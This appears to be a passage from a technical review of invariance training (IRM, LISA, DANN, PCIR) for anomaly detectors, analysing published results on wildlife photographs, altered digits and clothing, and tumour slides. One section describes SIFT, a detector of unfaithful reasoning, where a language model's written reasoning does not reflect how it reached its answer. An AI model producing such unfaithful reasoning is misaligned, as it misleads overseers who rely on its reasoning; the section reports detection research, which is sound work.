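|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.810 | 96.6 | 0.820 | 95.8 |
| IRM | 0.813 | 96.7 | 0.827 | 96.0 |
| VREx | 0.813 | 96.7 | 0.819 | 95.5 |
| Group DRO | 0.829 | 96.6 | 0.834 | 95.7 |
| DANN | 0.811 | 96.1 | 0.823 | 96.3 |
| CDANN | 0.821 | 96.2 | 0.829 | 94.7 |

The largest gain over ERM is 0.019, while the standard deviation between runs ranges from 0.026 to 0.099, so no method clearly improved detection. None clearly hurt it either. This is close to an in-distribution test of an anomaly detector, since neither the birds nor the empty scenes have a new style. IRM left the result unchanged.

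Ming and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the loophole that Rosenfeld and colleagues found in IRM when there are too few environments. In the earlier example, the best weight on the sum of the two style features is 4, so an image with no relevant content but a style sum of 4 gets a logit of 16 and a confidence above 99.9999%. Ming and colleagues prove that such inputs exist for any level of confidence, but not that the trained networks used this loophole.

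A simpler explanation is the tuning. Ming and colleagues chose their settings on a random fifth of the training images, where ignoring the background helps little. The networks that Ahmed and colleagues tuned in-distribution also stayed close to ERM. The accuracies in the table are averages over in-distribution images, so they don't show whether IRM made the classifiers rely less on the background. This comparison used only the energy score, so the effect of IRM on the distance score also remains open.

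### Detectors of unfaithful reasoning

IRM made a bigger difference in *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), which deals with text. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer. SIFT classifies reasoning as faithful or unfaithful from how the model's internal activations change between layers and between steps. Unlike an anomaly detector, it was trained on labelled examples of both.

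SIFT was trained with both IRM and DANN. The environments were changes that shouldn't affect its verdict, such as paraphrasing or translating the text. These changes flipped the verdict 10% of the time, compared with 21% without IRM and 18% without DANN.

When Mohammad and colleagues trained SIFT on text from four language models, removing IRM raised the in-distribution AUROC from 0.79 to 0.80 but lowered the AUROC on text from other models from 0.65 to 0.61. In another comparison, SIFT had an in-distribution AUROC of 0.75, while the five existing detectors they tested scored 0.77 to 0.85. IRM accounts for little of that gap, since removing it raised SIFT's AUROC only to 0.76. SIFT also gave no verdict on 51% of the texts, to meet a target error rate.

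Shift was the main cause of instability in five of the six detectors that Mohammad and colleagues tested, although they conclude that over 80% of detector instability comes from sampling noise. They estimated the noise by training each detector four times with different random seeds and counting how often the verdicts on the same text disagreed. Noise accounts for about 30% of the total flip rate in four of the five existing detectors and 27% in SIFT. Their conclusion holds only for the remaining detector, which scores the stability of the language model's attention patterns. Noise accounts for 0.232 of its total flip rate of 0.282.

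Invariance training seems to reduce noise, so noise still matters for judging IRM. The variance of SIFT's features between training runs was 0.088 without IRM and 0.041 with it. Averaging the predictions of several runs also reduces noise. Averaging four runs added 0.04 to a combined score for stability, sensitivity to real changes and the share of texts that get a verdict, while training with IRM and DANN added 0.02 to 0.03. A simpler detector trained by ERM and averaged over four runs scored 0.66, the same as a single run of SIFT with both invariance methods.

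## Wildlife photographs: eight detectors on IRM and LISA encoders

The strongest direct evidence for environment-aware pretraining comes from the iWildCam photographs. In a short paper for a 2022 workshop on distribution shifts, Smeu and colleagues pretrained encoders on these photographs with several methods, then ran the same eight detectors on each encoder. On average, the detectors detected unfamiliar animals better with the IRM encoder than with the ERM encoder, and better still with the LISA encoder. But most of IRM's lead comes from one detector, and an encoder trained without labels did nearly as well as LISA's.

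### Why invariance might help a detector

Smeu and colleagues distinguish four cases, depending on whether style, content, both or neither change between training and test. Only style changes when a known species walks past a new camera, and methods like IRM and LISA are meant to handle this shift. Ordinary anomaly detectors are meant to detect changes in content alone, such as a new species at a familiar camera. The researchers consider a new species at a new camera the most realistic case, and one that anomaly detection research had mostly ignored.

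Smeu and colleagues argue for combining invariance pretraining with anomaly detection because models can learn shortcuts such as relying on the background. More images from the same sources don't fix this, but environment labels can expose the shortcuts. The researchers expect robustness gained in pretraining to carry over to the detector, which then needs no environment labels of its own.

Networks trained on wildlife photographs can learn many shortcuts. Each camera stays in one place, so the same trees appear in thousands of photographs. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists camera angle, illumination, background and the mix of animals as varying greatly between iWildCam cameras. Koh and colleagues suspect that the varying mix leads networks to associate particular species with particular places.

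The last step of the argument is the weakest, because IRM's constraint doesn't force an encoder to discard the background. Only an experiment can show whether IRM pretraining removes enough style to help a detector.

### The recipe

iWildCam has no ready-made anomalies, so Smeu and colleagues used species that the encoder had never seen. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Treat every class with a label number below 125 as normal and the rest as anomalies. Divide the normal classes into two groups, and keep only cameras with enough photographs from all three sets.
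2. Train a ResNet-18, a small ResNet, to tell the two normal groups apart. Use ERM, IRM, LISA or a fourth method called Fish.
3. Fit a detector to the network's features for the normal photographs. The detector treats both groups as normal.
4. Test the detector on normal and anomalous photographs from cameras that neither training step used.

Training uses no anomalies, but the second step needs class labels for the normal images. Smeu and colleagues suggest that users without such labels invent a task. Carvalho and colleagues object that anomaly detection datasets rarely include the extra labels.

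The choice of task makes the encoder less likely to discard features that a detector can use. The two groups together can contain up to 125 classes. Unless the numbering happens to put similar animals together, the network has to recognise many different animals to sort them, which should leave it with more features useful for detecting a new kind of animal.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced Fish, which favours solutions where a training step that helps one environment also tends to help the others. It adds a term to the loss that rewards a large inner product between the gradients from different environments. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 2) at one camera and (1, −2) at another. The inner product is 1 − 4 = −3. Decreasing the first weight slightly lowers the loss at both cameras, but any small change to the second lowers it at one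 and raises it at the other.

### The eight detectors

Smeu and colleagues chose detectors that define "abnormal" in different ways, mostly using implementations from PyOD, an open-source library:

- **Isolation forest** splits the feature space at random and counts how few splits it takes to separate an image from the others.
- **INNE** draws small random samples of normal images and measures how isolated a new image is from them.
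- **LODA** projects the features onto many random lines, makes a histogram along each, and looks for images that fall in nearly empty bins.
- **OCSVM**, the one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the normal images.
- **PCA**, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which normal features vary, and looks for images that deviate where normal images hardly do.
- **LOF**, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the space is around an image with how crowded it is around the image's neighbours.
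- **KNN** measures the distance to the k-th nearest normal image.
- **KDE**, kernel density estimation, places a smooth bump on every normal image and adds up their heights at the new image's position.

These detectors can give completely different results on the same features. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) gives simple examples. If anomalies lie in the middle of a ring of normal points, isolation forest and LODA detect them poorly, while LOF and nearest-neighbour methods detect them easily. If the anomalies form a separate cluster some distance away, LOF tends to classify some of them as normal, while the other methods don't.

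### The scores

The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50. "Untrained" is a network with random weights. MoCo v3 and EA-MoCo are forms of contrastive pretraining, which needs no class labels.

| Detector | Untrained | ERM | Fish | IRM | LISA | MoCo v3 | EA-MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 65.2 | 63.1 | 68.0 | 64.3 | 75.2 | 68.4 | 70.9 |
| INNE | 50.1 | 67.7 | 66.1 | 68.7 | 76.5 | 71.9 | 77.0 |
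| LODA | 65.1 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 71.1 |
| OCSVM | 57.9 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| PCA | 64.1 | 40.4 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 55.6 | 63.9 | 67.7 |
| LOF | 43.2 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 65.1 | 68.3 | 60.9 |
| KNN | 73.2 | 75.7 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 78.9 | 77.0 |
| KDE | 62.6 | 65.1 | 59.4 | 67.0 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Mean | 60.2 | 63.0 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 71.7 |

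Every environment-aware method beats ERM on average, IRM by 3.7 points, LISA by 8.1 and EA-MoCo by 8.7. Smeu and colleagues conclude that environment-aware encoders consistently improve a wide range of detectors.

However, the scores vary a lot around these means. The next table gives the means recalculated without PCA and the best detector's score for each encoder.

| Encoder | Mean of all eight | Mean without PCA | Best detector |
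|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.2 | 59.6 | 73.2 (KNN) |
| ERM | 63.0 | 66.3 | 75.7 (KNN) |
| Fish | 65.1 | 65.3 | 72.0 (KNN) |
| IRM | 66.8 | 67.1 | 77.7 (KNN) |
| LISA | 71.1 | 73.3 | 78.4 (OCSVM) |
| MoCo v3 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 78.9 (KNN) |
| EA-MoCo | 71.7 | 72.3 | 77.8 (KDE) |

In practice, a user deploys one detector. Someone who knew which detector suited each encoder would gain 2.0 points by replacing ERM with IRM, and 2.7 by replacing it with LISA. Identifying that detector takes labelled anomalies, which most users don't have, so an encoder that works with many detectors is still useful. The size of the benefit depends on how the user would otherwise have chosen a detector.

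### IRM's gain comes from PCA

PCA scores 40.4 with the ERM encoder and 64.4 with the IRM encoder. This 24-point difference accounts for 3.0 points of IRM's 3.7-point average lead over ERM. Without PCA, the lead is 0.8 points. Fish depends on PCA even more. It does worse than ERM with five of the eight detectors, and without PCA its mean is about a point lower than ERM's.

With PCA, the untrained network scores 64.1, practically the same as IRM's 64.4, so IRM pretraining merely avoided whatever went wrong with ERM. ERM's score of 40.4 is worse than guessing. Reversing the detector's ranking would raise it to 59.6, not far below IRM's score, so the ERM features did contain some information about the anomalies, although a user without labelled anomalies couldn't know to reverse the scores.

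Smeu and colleagues don't explain the failure, but PCA's scoring method suggests a cause. *ADBench* (2022), a comparison of anomaly detectors, describes the usual PCA score as the error left after projecting an image onto the main directions of variation. PyOD's version adds up distances, giving more weight to the directions in which normal images vary least. Suppose a score divides each squared deviation by the variance, and the features have variance 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. A deviation of 3 in the first direction adds 9 to the score, while a deviation of only 0.05 in the second adds 25.

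A network trained only to separate two groups may well produce features that barely vary in many directions. Small effects of a new camera could then dominate the score, which would explain a result near 50. A result below 50 requires the normal photographs to deviate more than the anomalies, perhaps because familiar animals activate the learned features more strongly. Checking this would require examining the features.

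With the other detectors, IRM has a small and fairly regular advantage. It gains between 0.3 and 2.4 points with six of them and loses 3.0 with OCSVM. This pattern could still be due to chance, because all eight detectors use the same encoder and a single training run that happened to turn out well would help most of them.

A different random seed could easily produce a 0.8-point difference in AUROC. ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 varied far more than that between runs. AUROC on wildlife photographs may vary less, but a lead this small on a single encoder doesn't count as evidence that IRM helps.

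IRM did no harm, even though it did very badly as a species classifier on the same dataset. One possible reason is that the recipe uses two large groups instead of many rare species and drops cameras with too few photographs, where IRM's penalty is least reliable. Another is that detection in this experiment doesn't depend much on how well the encoder classifies, as the untrained network's scores suggest.

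### LISA helps most detectors but not nearest neighbours

LISA's advantage doesn't depend on PCA. It leads ERM by 7.1 points without PCA, and its gains range from 10.1 to 12.3 points with isolation forest, LODA, OCSVM and KDE, which work in quite different ways.

The exception matters because KNN is the detector that works best with ERM. It scores 75.7 with the ERM encoder but 66.9 with LISA's, below the 73.2 it reaches with an untrained network. A user running KNN on ERM features would lose 8.8 points by switching only the encoder to LISA, and would have to change the detector too to benefit from the switch.

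LISA's features must therefore place anomalies where detectors that consider the overall distribution find them more easily than KNN does. A few stray training images could have this effect. For example, if nearly all normal images lie between −1 and 1 on a single feature and a handful of strays lie at 4, KNN scores a new species at 4.1 as more normal than a familiar animal at 1.5, because the new species is closer to its nearest training images. A detector that measures distance from the centre ranks the two correctly. Labelling errors in iWildCam might supply such strays. According to *Accuracy on the Line*, the labels come from annotations of whole video sequences, so some photographs may be wrongly labelled as containing an animal. But this doesn't explain why LISA would be affected more than ERM.

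With the LISA encoder, KNN scored 66.9 and KDE scored 77.4, although both depend on distances to normal images. The width of KDE's kernels may explain the difference. KDE behaves like a nearest-neighbour method only when its kernels are narrow. When they are very wide, it ranks images by their average squared distance to all the training images, which equals the squared distance to the training mean plus a constant, so the ranking depends only on distance from the mean. Smeu and colleagues used the same default settings for every encoder, so whether the kernels were wide or narrow depended on the scale of each encoder's features. With LISA, KDE scored almost the same as OCSVM, which is consistent with wide kernels.

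As in the classification experiments, it is also unclear whether LISA's gains came from invariance, resampling or blending. Smeu and colleagues didn't include an ERM encoder with balanced sampling and another with ordinary mixup, which would have separated these effects. They also don't report the weight of IRM's penalty or how often LISA used each pairing rule.

### Contrastive pretraining without class labels

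The fifth method, MoCo v3, uses no class or camera labels. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, studied it as a way to train image encoders without labels. It makes two randomly altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping them and changing their colours. It then trains the network to give the two versions similar features, and to keep those features different from the features of other photographs. If q and k₊ are the features of the two versions and the k₋ are those of other photographs in the batch, the loss is

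−ln [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / (exp(q·k₊/τ) + Σ exp(q·k₋/τ)) ],

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar features. Take τ = 0.2 and three other photographs. If q has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with each of the others, the loss is 0.14. If the similarity with the partner is also 0.2, the loss rises to 1.39, because nothing then distinguishes the partner from the rest.

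MoCo v3 scores higher than ERM with all eight detectors, which neither IRM nor LISA does. Its mean of 70.4 is 0.7 points below LISA's, although LISA leads by 2.0 points without PCA. With KNN, MoCo v3 reaches 78.9, the highest score in the experiment.

Two things probably help it. Telling each photograph apart from all the others requires more detail than sorting animals into two groups, so the features are more likely to contain what distinguishes a new species. The random alterations also teach the network to ignore some differences in colour and framing. This form of invariance to style comes from the choice of alterations rather than from comparing cameras.

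Smeu and colleagues then made the method environment-aware, and called the result EA-MoCo. The change concerns how the network gets its pairs:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on photographs from all the training cameras.
2. Measure the distances between all photographs in the autoencoder's compressed form.
3. For each photograph, choose another training camera at random and find the closest photograph from that camera.
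4. Train as in MoCo v3, with an altered version of the first photograph and the unaltered second photograph as the pair.

This resembles LISA's same-label rule, but uses the distance instead of the class label. If the closest photograph from the other camera shows the same species, the network learns from the pair to ignore the change of camera. But an autoencoder has to reproduce the background as well as the animal, so the closest photograph may instead show a different species in similar vegetation or light. The network then learns to ignore the kind of difference that a detector needs.

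On average, the pairs helped slightly. EA-MoCo beats MoCo v3 with six of the eight detectors, and its mean is 1.3 points higher. It scores 1.9 points lower with KNN and 7.4 lower with LOF. Of the paper's headline improvement of 8.7 points over ERM, 7.4 therefore come from switching to contrastive pretraining and 1.3 from using the camera labels. In the paper's table, EA-MoCo and LISA each score best with three detectors and MoCo v3 with two, although Smeu and colleagues write in their workshop poster that EA-MoCo scores best with most detectors.

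Encoders trained on other data did much worse. A MoCo v3 encoder averaged 63.8 and a ResNet averaged 61.2, about one point above the untrained network. Training on photographs from the cameras' own surroundings evidently mattered at least as much as the choice between ERM and IRM. The detector again made a large difference. KNN scored well above average with MoCo v3, at 76.5, but below average with the ResNet, at 57.8.

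### What an untrained network can detect

KNN scores 73.2 with features from an untrained network, only 2.5 points less than with ERM's. Isolation forest, LODA and PCA score higher with the untrained features than with ERM's. Random filters still respond to brightness, contrast and texture, so some of the anomalous species must tend to appear in photographs that differ in these respects. Large animals that fill the frame could produce such a difference, as could species that are mostly active at night.

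A detector may also score above chance by picking up differences between cameras. Smeu and colleagues kept only cameras with photographs from all three sets of classes, but the proportions can still vary from camera to camera. Suppose there are two test cameras with 100 photographs each, and anomalies make up 40 of the photographs at the first camera and 60 at the second. A detector that ignores the animals and assigns every photograph from the second camera the same higher anomaly score has an AUROC of 0.60 when the two cameras are pooled, but only 0.5 within either camera.

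If this happened with the iWildCam cameras, part of each encoder's score reflects sensitivity to style, and an encoder that ignored the camera could lose points. It could equally gain points if anomalies are more common at the cameras that look most familiar. Calculating the AUROC for each camera and averaging the results would remove the problem. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023) averaged over test environments in this way for a later method that drops style features from a frozen encoder. The 2022 paper doesn't specify how it combined results across cameras.

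### No test on familiar cameras

All the test photographs come from unseen cameras, so the experiment can't show whether environment-aware pretraining reduces in-distribution performance, or by how much. iWildCam could have provided that comparison, because its standard version includes 8,154 test photographs from the training cameras.

Without that comparison, readers also can't tell invariance from a general improvement, because the published scores are consistent with both. Suppose ERM scored 70 on familiar cameras and LISA scored 80. LISA would then lose about 9 points when the camera changed and ERM about 7, so LISA would be the better encoder but no less sensitive to the shift. If both scored 75 on familiar cameras, LISA would lose 4 points and ERM 12, which would be good evidence that LISA had made the features more invariant.

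The tuning of the detectors is less of a concern. Smeu and colleagues chose the settings that scored best with the ERM encoder and kept them for the other encoders. If anything, this favours ERM, and tuning for each encoder separately might have widened the gaps. However, choosing settings by AUROC requires anomalies, and the data splits on the poster have anomalies only in the test set. Unless there was a separate validation set, all the scores may be somewhat higher than a user could expect. They are modest even so, since EA-MoCo's mean of 71.7 still implies that a familiar animal gets a higher anomaly score than an unfamiliar one in more than a quarter of pairs.

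The paper reports one score for each combination of encoder and detector, without error bars, on one dataset with one division into normal and anomalous classes. A cut-off other than 125 would change which species are anomalies and what the encoder learns in pretraining. LISA's lead over ERM is large enough and covers enough detectors that it would probably survive some of these changes. There is much less reason to expect IRM's lead to survive them. When Carvalho and colleagues tried the same approach on altered digits and clothing, both methods made detectors worse.

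## MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: a sharp drop after invariant pretraining

Smeu and colleagues ran simple detectors on frozen features from wildlife photographs. Carvalho and colleagues tried the same kind of pretraining with deep detectors on altered images of digits and clothing, and report that it made every detector much worse. This result is the main direct evidence against environment-aware pretraining, and it appears in a short passage and a figure in an appendix to their paper on PCIR, a different remedy that adds an invariance term to the detector's own loss.

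### Digits and clothing with adjustable style

The set-up comes from *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for testing whether vision networks rely on shortcuts. It lets researchers set six properties of an image independently. The object's shape determines its class, while hue, lightness, texture, position and size are treated as style.

Carvalho and colleagues applied this to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images, and enlarged the images to 256 × 256 pixels. In MNIST, one digit is normal and every other digit is an anomaly. In Fashion-MNIST, one type of garment is normal and one other type is the anomaly. The detectors train on normal images from two environments that differ in all five style properties.

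The first of the five test sets is in-distribution, and each later set adds one change to those before it: first a new hue, then a new texture, a new lightness and a new position. The researchers deliberately kept the changes subtle and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

This design has two advantages over the wildlife experiment. It includes an in-distribution test, so a loss of ordinary performance is visible, and the researchers know exactly what changes between test sets.

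The test is also harder than it looks, because the five style properties always switch together during training. One environment has one complete set of values and the other has a different set. The hue, for example, never changes on its own, so even the mildest shifted test set contains an unfamiliar combination. Eulig and colleagues found that common vision networks could usually learn to ignore a shortcut if enough training images contradicted it, but were much less able to learn this from the way properties combined. Some methods designed to prevent shortcut learning had the same weakness.

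### Six deep detectors

Carvalho and colleagues worked with six detectors:

- STFPM is a student–teacher detector that compares the two networks' features at several layers.
- Reverse Distillation, also known as RD4AD, compresses the teacher's features and trains the student to reconstruct them.
- CFA adapts the features of image patches to the normal images and compares new patches with a stored set.
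- MeanShift fine-tunes a pretrained encoder by contrastive learning, using angles measured from the average of the normal images' features.
- CSI trains an encoder by contrastive learning and treats rotated or rearranged copies of normal images as stand-ins for anomalies.
- Red PANDA uses labels for distracting properties to train an encoder whose features leave them out.

Much like the simple nearest-neighbour detector, MeanShift and Red PANDA score images by their distance to the nearest normal ones, but they first train the encoder further. STFPM and Reverse Distillation keep the pretrained teacher fixed and train a second network. CSI is the only one of the six that normally starts from random weights.

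The experiments on altered images use five detectors. They leave out CFA because the researchers tried many settings and couldn't get it to work on those images.

### How the detectors degrade on their own

The table gives each detector's AUROC on Fashion-MNIST without PCIR or invariant pretraining.

| Detector | In-distribution | Hue | + texture | + lightness | + position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
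| STFPM | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.516 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.737 | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.582 | 0.543 |
| MeanShift | 0.751 | 0.701 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.643 |
| CSI | 0.691 | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| Red PANDA | 0.729 | 0.693 | 0.672 | 0.637 | 0.614 |

The average falls from 0.732 to 0.572. Three of the five detectors perform close to chance, even though the researchers meant the changes to be subtle.

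STFPM and MeanShift start with similar scores, but a new hue lowers STFPM's by 0.222 and MeanShift's by only 0.050. This may be because STFPM compares features at several layers, including early ones that respond strongly to colour. MeanShift's contrastive training may include random colour changes, which would make it somewhat less sensitive to them. CSI is trained in a similar way and loses 0.062.

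The new hue causes a larger average drop than the other three changes combined (0.089 against 0.071), but STFPM accounts for half of the hue's drop. Without STFPM, the average drop is 0.056 from the hue and 0.085 from the other changes. The changes always come in the same order, so the table can't show how large a drop a new position would cause by itself.

Normal images and anomalies in each test set undergo the same changes in style. Raising every score equally would not change the AUROC, so the new style must affect some images' scores more than others. For example, if each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and anomalies score 0.95 higher on average, the AUROC is 0.75. If the new style then adds a different random amount to each score, with a standard deviation of 3, the average gap is still 0.95 but the AUROC drops to 0.58.

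These detectors are described as having no defence against shift, but Red PANDA is a partial exception because it already uses labels for style. It loses the least after the change of hue (0.036). After all four changes, however, it has lost 0.115, slightly more than MeanShift's 0.108, so the labels seem to have given it little lasting advantage.

### The duplicated MNIST table

The preprint's table for altered MNIST images, which would be a useful second set of baselines, repeats its table for the Camelyon17 tumour slides with two training hospitals. All 60 scores and their error margins are the same to the third decimal place.

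The numbers in the supposed MNIST table almost certainly belong to Camelyon17. The table includes scores for CFA, which Carvalho and colleagues couldn't get to work on altered digits. It also shows five of the six unmodified detectors improving from the first column to the second, where the hue changes, with STFPM rising from 0.850 to 0.883. Yet the researchers describe performance as falling almost steadily as changes accumulate. In the Camelyon17 table, the first two columns are two training hospitals, and it would not be odd for a detector to do better at one than the other.

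This looks like a copying error, and it leaves the MNIST half of the experiment without usable baseline scores. The Fashion-MNIST table has its own numbers and correctly omits CFA, so there is no similar reason to doubt it.

### What happened after IRM or LISA pretraining

Carvalho and colleagues then tested the same detectors on the same images, using encoders pretrained with IRM or LISA, following the approach of Smeu and colleagues. They report that performance dropped sharply compared with the ordinary detectors, for every method and on both datasets. The pretrained versions were also less robust to shift than the versions with PCIR.

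The paper presents the scores as bar charts, with the in-distribution result drawn behind the shifted one. Its tables of exact scores cover only the ordinary detectors and PCIR, and its written summary doesn't separate the in-distribution drop from the drop under shift, or IRM's results from LISA's.

If STFPM's drop on Fashion-MNIST really was sharp, most of it was probably in-distribution. Its baseline scores on the shifted sets are between 0.516 and 0.530, so it can lose at most 0.03 there before reaching chance. To fall sharply under shift, it would have to start ranking normal clothes as more abnormal than the anomalies. In-distribution, it can lose about 0.25 before reaching chance.

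A large in-distribution loss would be a more serious failure than a lack of robustness. Style is irrelevant to whether a garment is normal in this experiment, so such a loss suggests that pretraining damaged the features that describe the garment itself.

Invariance may not have caused the drop. The ordinary versions of STFPM, Reverse Distillation, MeanShift and Red PANDA use general-purpose pretrained encoders, such as a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Replacing one of these with an IRM encoder changes the training images, task and method all at once. Smeu and colleagues compared IRM and LISA with an ERM encoder trained on the same photographs and the same task. Carvalho and colleagues describe no such encoder, so their result can't separate the effect of IRM or LISA from the effect of pretraining on something other than ImageNet.

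They were also testing a rival to their own method, and researchers commonly put less effort into a competitor's method. They tried six weights for PCIR, from 0.001 to 100, and list the best one for each detector and dataset. They describe no comparable search for LISA's pairing rules or for the weight of IRM's penalty, although IRM is unusually sensitive to its settings.

Cao and colleagues, who measured how coloured patches affected detectors fitted on MNIST digits, provide some support from the same year. Their own detector substantially outperformed methods designed for out-of-distribution generalisation on four datasets with various shifts. But they too were comparing a new method with its rivals, and doing worse than a specialised detector is a much milder failure than dropping well below an ordinary one.

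### The missing pretraining task

The most important detail missing from the account is the task used to pretrain the encoders. Smeu and colleagues had many normal species and trained the network to tell two groups of them apart. Altered MNIST has only one normal digit, so its normal images contain no classes to separate.

LISA needs at least two classes. With only one class, a network that ignores its input could nearly minimize the IRM objective. For example, if every image has the label 1, a network that outputs a logit of 10 for all of them has a loss of about 0.00005 and an IRM penalty close to zero.

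Carvalho and colleagues must therefore have used a different task or different data, but they don't say which. They could have trained the encoder to recognise all ten digits. Every digit except the normal one is an anomaly in this experiment, so the encoder would have seen labelled examples of the anomalies it later had to detect. That should make detection easier, so a sharp drop would suggest a fault in the training.

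Another option is a pretraining task that needs only the normal digit, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The encoder would then probably learn about orientation but little about what distinguishes a 4 from a 9. A drop in performance would therefore be unsurprising and would provide almost no evidence about IRM or LISA.

Fashion-MNIST is a cleaner choice because the experiment uses only two of its ten garment types, which leaves eight for pretraining the encoder without showing it any anomalies. These eight classes would also make it fairly easy to find out what caused the drop.

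### Lost features

Any explanation of the drop has to cover five detectors and two very different methods, since IRM uses a penalty and LISA doesn't. Two of the detectors leave the encoder unchanged, while the other three train it further. All these runs use an encoder pretrained on a new task, so that task and its data are the likely causes.

The pretraining task may have been too easy. A network trained to tell trousers from boots can rely on their rough outlines, and may discard the details of collars and sleeves that distinguish a shirt from a coat. Losing these details would hurt both distance-based and teacher–student detectors. If the teacher's features hardly vary, the student can easily copy them even on anomalies, so the mismatch between their features is small for every image.

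One test would be to pretrain encoders by ERM on two, four and eight of the unused garment types, with the same two environments and the same number of images each time, and run the same detector on all of them. If the in-distribution AUROC is low with two types and rises with more, the task alone can explain the drop, without invariance. It would also help to train a linear classifier on the encoder's frozen features, using labelled normal images and anomalies. This would only be a diagnostic, since a real user wouldn't have the labels. If the classifier can't separate the two garments, the features have probably lost most of the relevant information. If it can, the information is still there and the detector isn't using it.

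Any pretraining on small pictures of digits or clothes may also be too narrow, however many classes it includes. An encoder trained on ImageNet's thousand classes of varied photographs has learned about edges, textures and shapes that don't appear in MNIST. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) supports the idea that methods for out-of-distribution generalisation don't make up for such gaps. It examines methods that start from large pretrained models like CLIP. Their accuracy was close to perfect on images whose pretrained features already matched their labels well, but could be almost zero where the match was poor. The methods largely failed to learn new general features from their own training data.

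Two results suggest that narrow pretraining isn't the whole explanation. CSI normally starts from random weights, so it had no ImageNet features to lose, yet Carvalho and colleagues report a sharp decrease for all the methods they tested. On the wildlife photographs, a ResNet trained on other data did slightly worse on average than an ERM encoder trained on pictures from the cameras themselves. But wildlife photographs are much more varied than MNIST, so narrow pretraining may do harm here even if it does none on the photographs.

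One could test this explanation by applying IRM and LISA to ImageNet itself. Giving half the photographs a different tint and texture would create two artificial environments while keeping the same thousand classes, so the encoder would learn from images as varied as the baseline's. The control would be an ERM encoder trained on the same altered photographs. Any remaining drop relative to this control would have to come from the invariance method. If the drop disappeared, narrow data would be the likelier cause.

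### Further training of the detector

Deep detectors might also undo the invariance. MeanShift, CSI and Red PANDA all train the encoder on normal images after pretraining, and the ordinary versions of MeanShift and CSI include nothing to preserve the invariance gained from IRM or LISA. If hue helps distinguish normal images from one another, training with a contrastive loss may make the encoder sensitive to it again.

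This could explain why pretraining brought no gain, but it hardly explains why pretraining did harm. An encoder that lost only its invariance should perform about as well as the ordinary one. The explanation also doesn't fit STFPM and Reverse Distillation, which don't retrain the teacher.

Those two detectors have a different problem. They rely partly on the teacher's early layers, which IRM's penalty affects only indirectly and which may stay sensitive to style even if the penalty works well. This too would prevent a gain rather than cause a sharp loss.

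*Filter or Compensate* identifies a way invariance training can harm this kind of detector. It examines earlier work that trained Reverse Distillation to learn normality that doesn't depend on the distribution, and finds that the teacher and student become misaligned, which causes detection failures. For example, if the student gives the same output for a red shirt and a blue one while the teacher's features still differ, even a normal shirt produces a mismatch. This applies only loosely to IRM and LISA pretraining, which changes the teacher before the student learns anything, so the student can then adjust to it.

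To check whether the deep detector's training causes the drop, one can score the same images with a plain nearest-neighbour detector on the encoder's features, straight after pretraining and again after that training. If detection is already poor the first time, the later training isn't responsible. A small classifier trained to predict the environment from the features of normal images would show whether invariance survives. With two equally common environments, accuracy near 50% means that the features reveal little about style. A rise from, say, 55% before the detector's training to 95% afterwards would mean that the training has made the features reveal style again.

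### A badly chosen penalty

Finally, the penalty may have been strong enough to cause the kind of collapse seen on Colored MNIST. A partly collapsed encoder would lower the scores of all five detectors, both in-distribution and under shift, which fits the reported pattern.

But LISA has no penalty, so if the drop was sharp for both methods, LISA's needs a separate explanation. One possible cause is the way LISA blends images. The two training environments differ in position as well as colour, so averaging two shirts from different environments gives a picture of two faint shirts in different places, still labelled as one shirt. Such blends are common in mixup and often harmless, but they may poorly prepare a detector to notice small differences in shape.

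The right test for IRM is to train with a range of penalty weights, starting from zero and keeping everything else fixed, and to record the AUROC and how much the features vary between images at each weight. A weight of zero is ordinary ERM, so that run provides the baseline the original experiment lacks. If the AUROC is already poor at zero, the penalty is not the main cause of the low score. If it is good at zero and falls together with the variation in the features, the network is collapsing, and a lighter penalty or one introduced later in training might prevent it.

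The equivalent for LISA would be to compare encoders trained on the same task with ERM, ERM with balanced sampling, ordinary mixup and LISA. If ordinary mixup does as badly as LISA while both ERM encoders do well, blending is the problem. The researcher should choose all of these settings on separate validation images with some change of style, since selecting on in-distribution images alone tends to favour settings that behave like ERM.

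## Putting the invariance term in the detector's own loss

Carvalho and colleagues mainly propose adding partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR) to each detector's loss, a term that penalises features whose distribution differs between environments. Pretraining does not change, and each detector still starts from its usual encoder and trains on normal samples. PCIR improved performance under shift for nearly every detector they tested, and often improved in-distribution performance too.

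### From a causal graph to a penalty

Carvalho and colleagues start from a causal graph in which a variable W is 0 for a normal sample and 1 for an anomaly. W determines the content Xₐ and may also influence the style Xₑ, while the environment E influences only the style. If the encoder's features Z depend on content alone, the features of normal samples have the same distribution in every environment.

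The simplest version of this condition is that Z is independent of E. That is too strict when W and E are confounded, meaning a hidden factor influences both. For example, a cancer centre may produce more tumour slides than a screening clinic, so even perfect features would have a different overall distribution at the two sites. The features of healthy slides alone should still match, so in this case Z only has to be independent of E given W.

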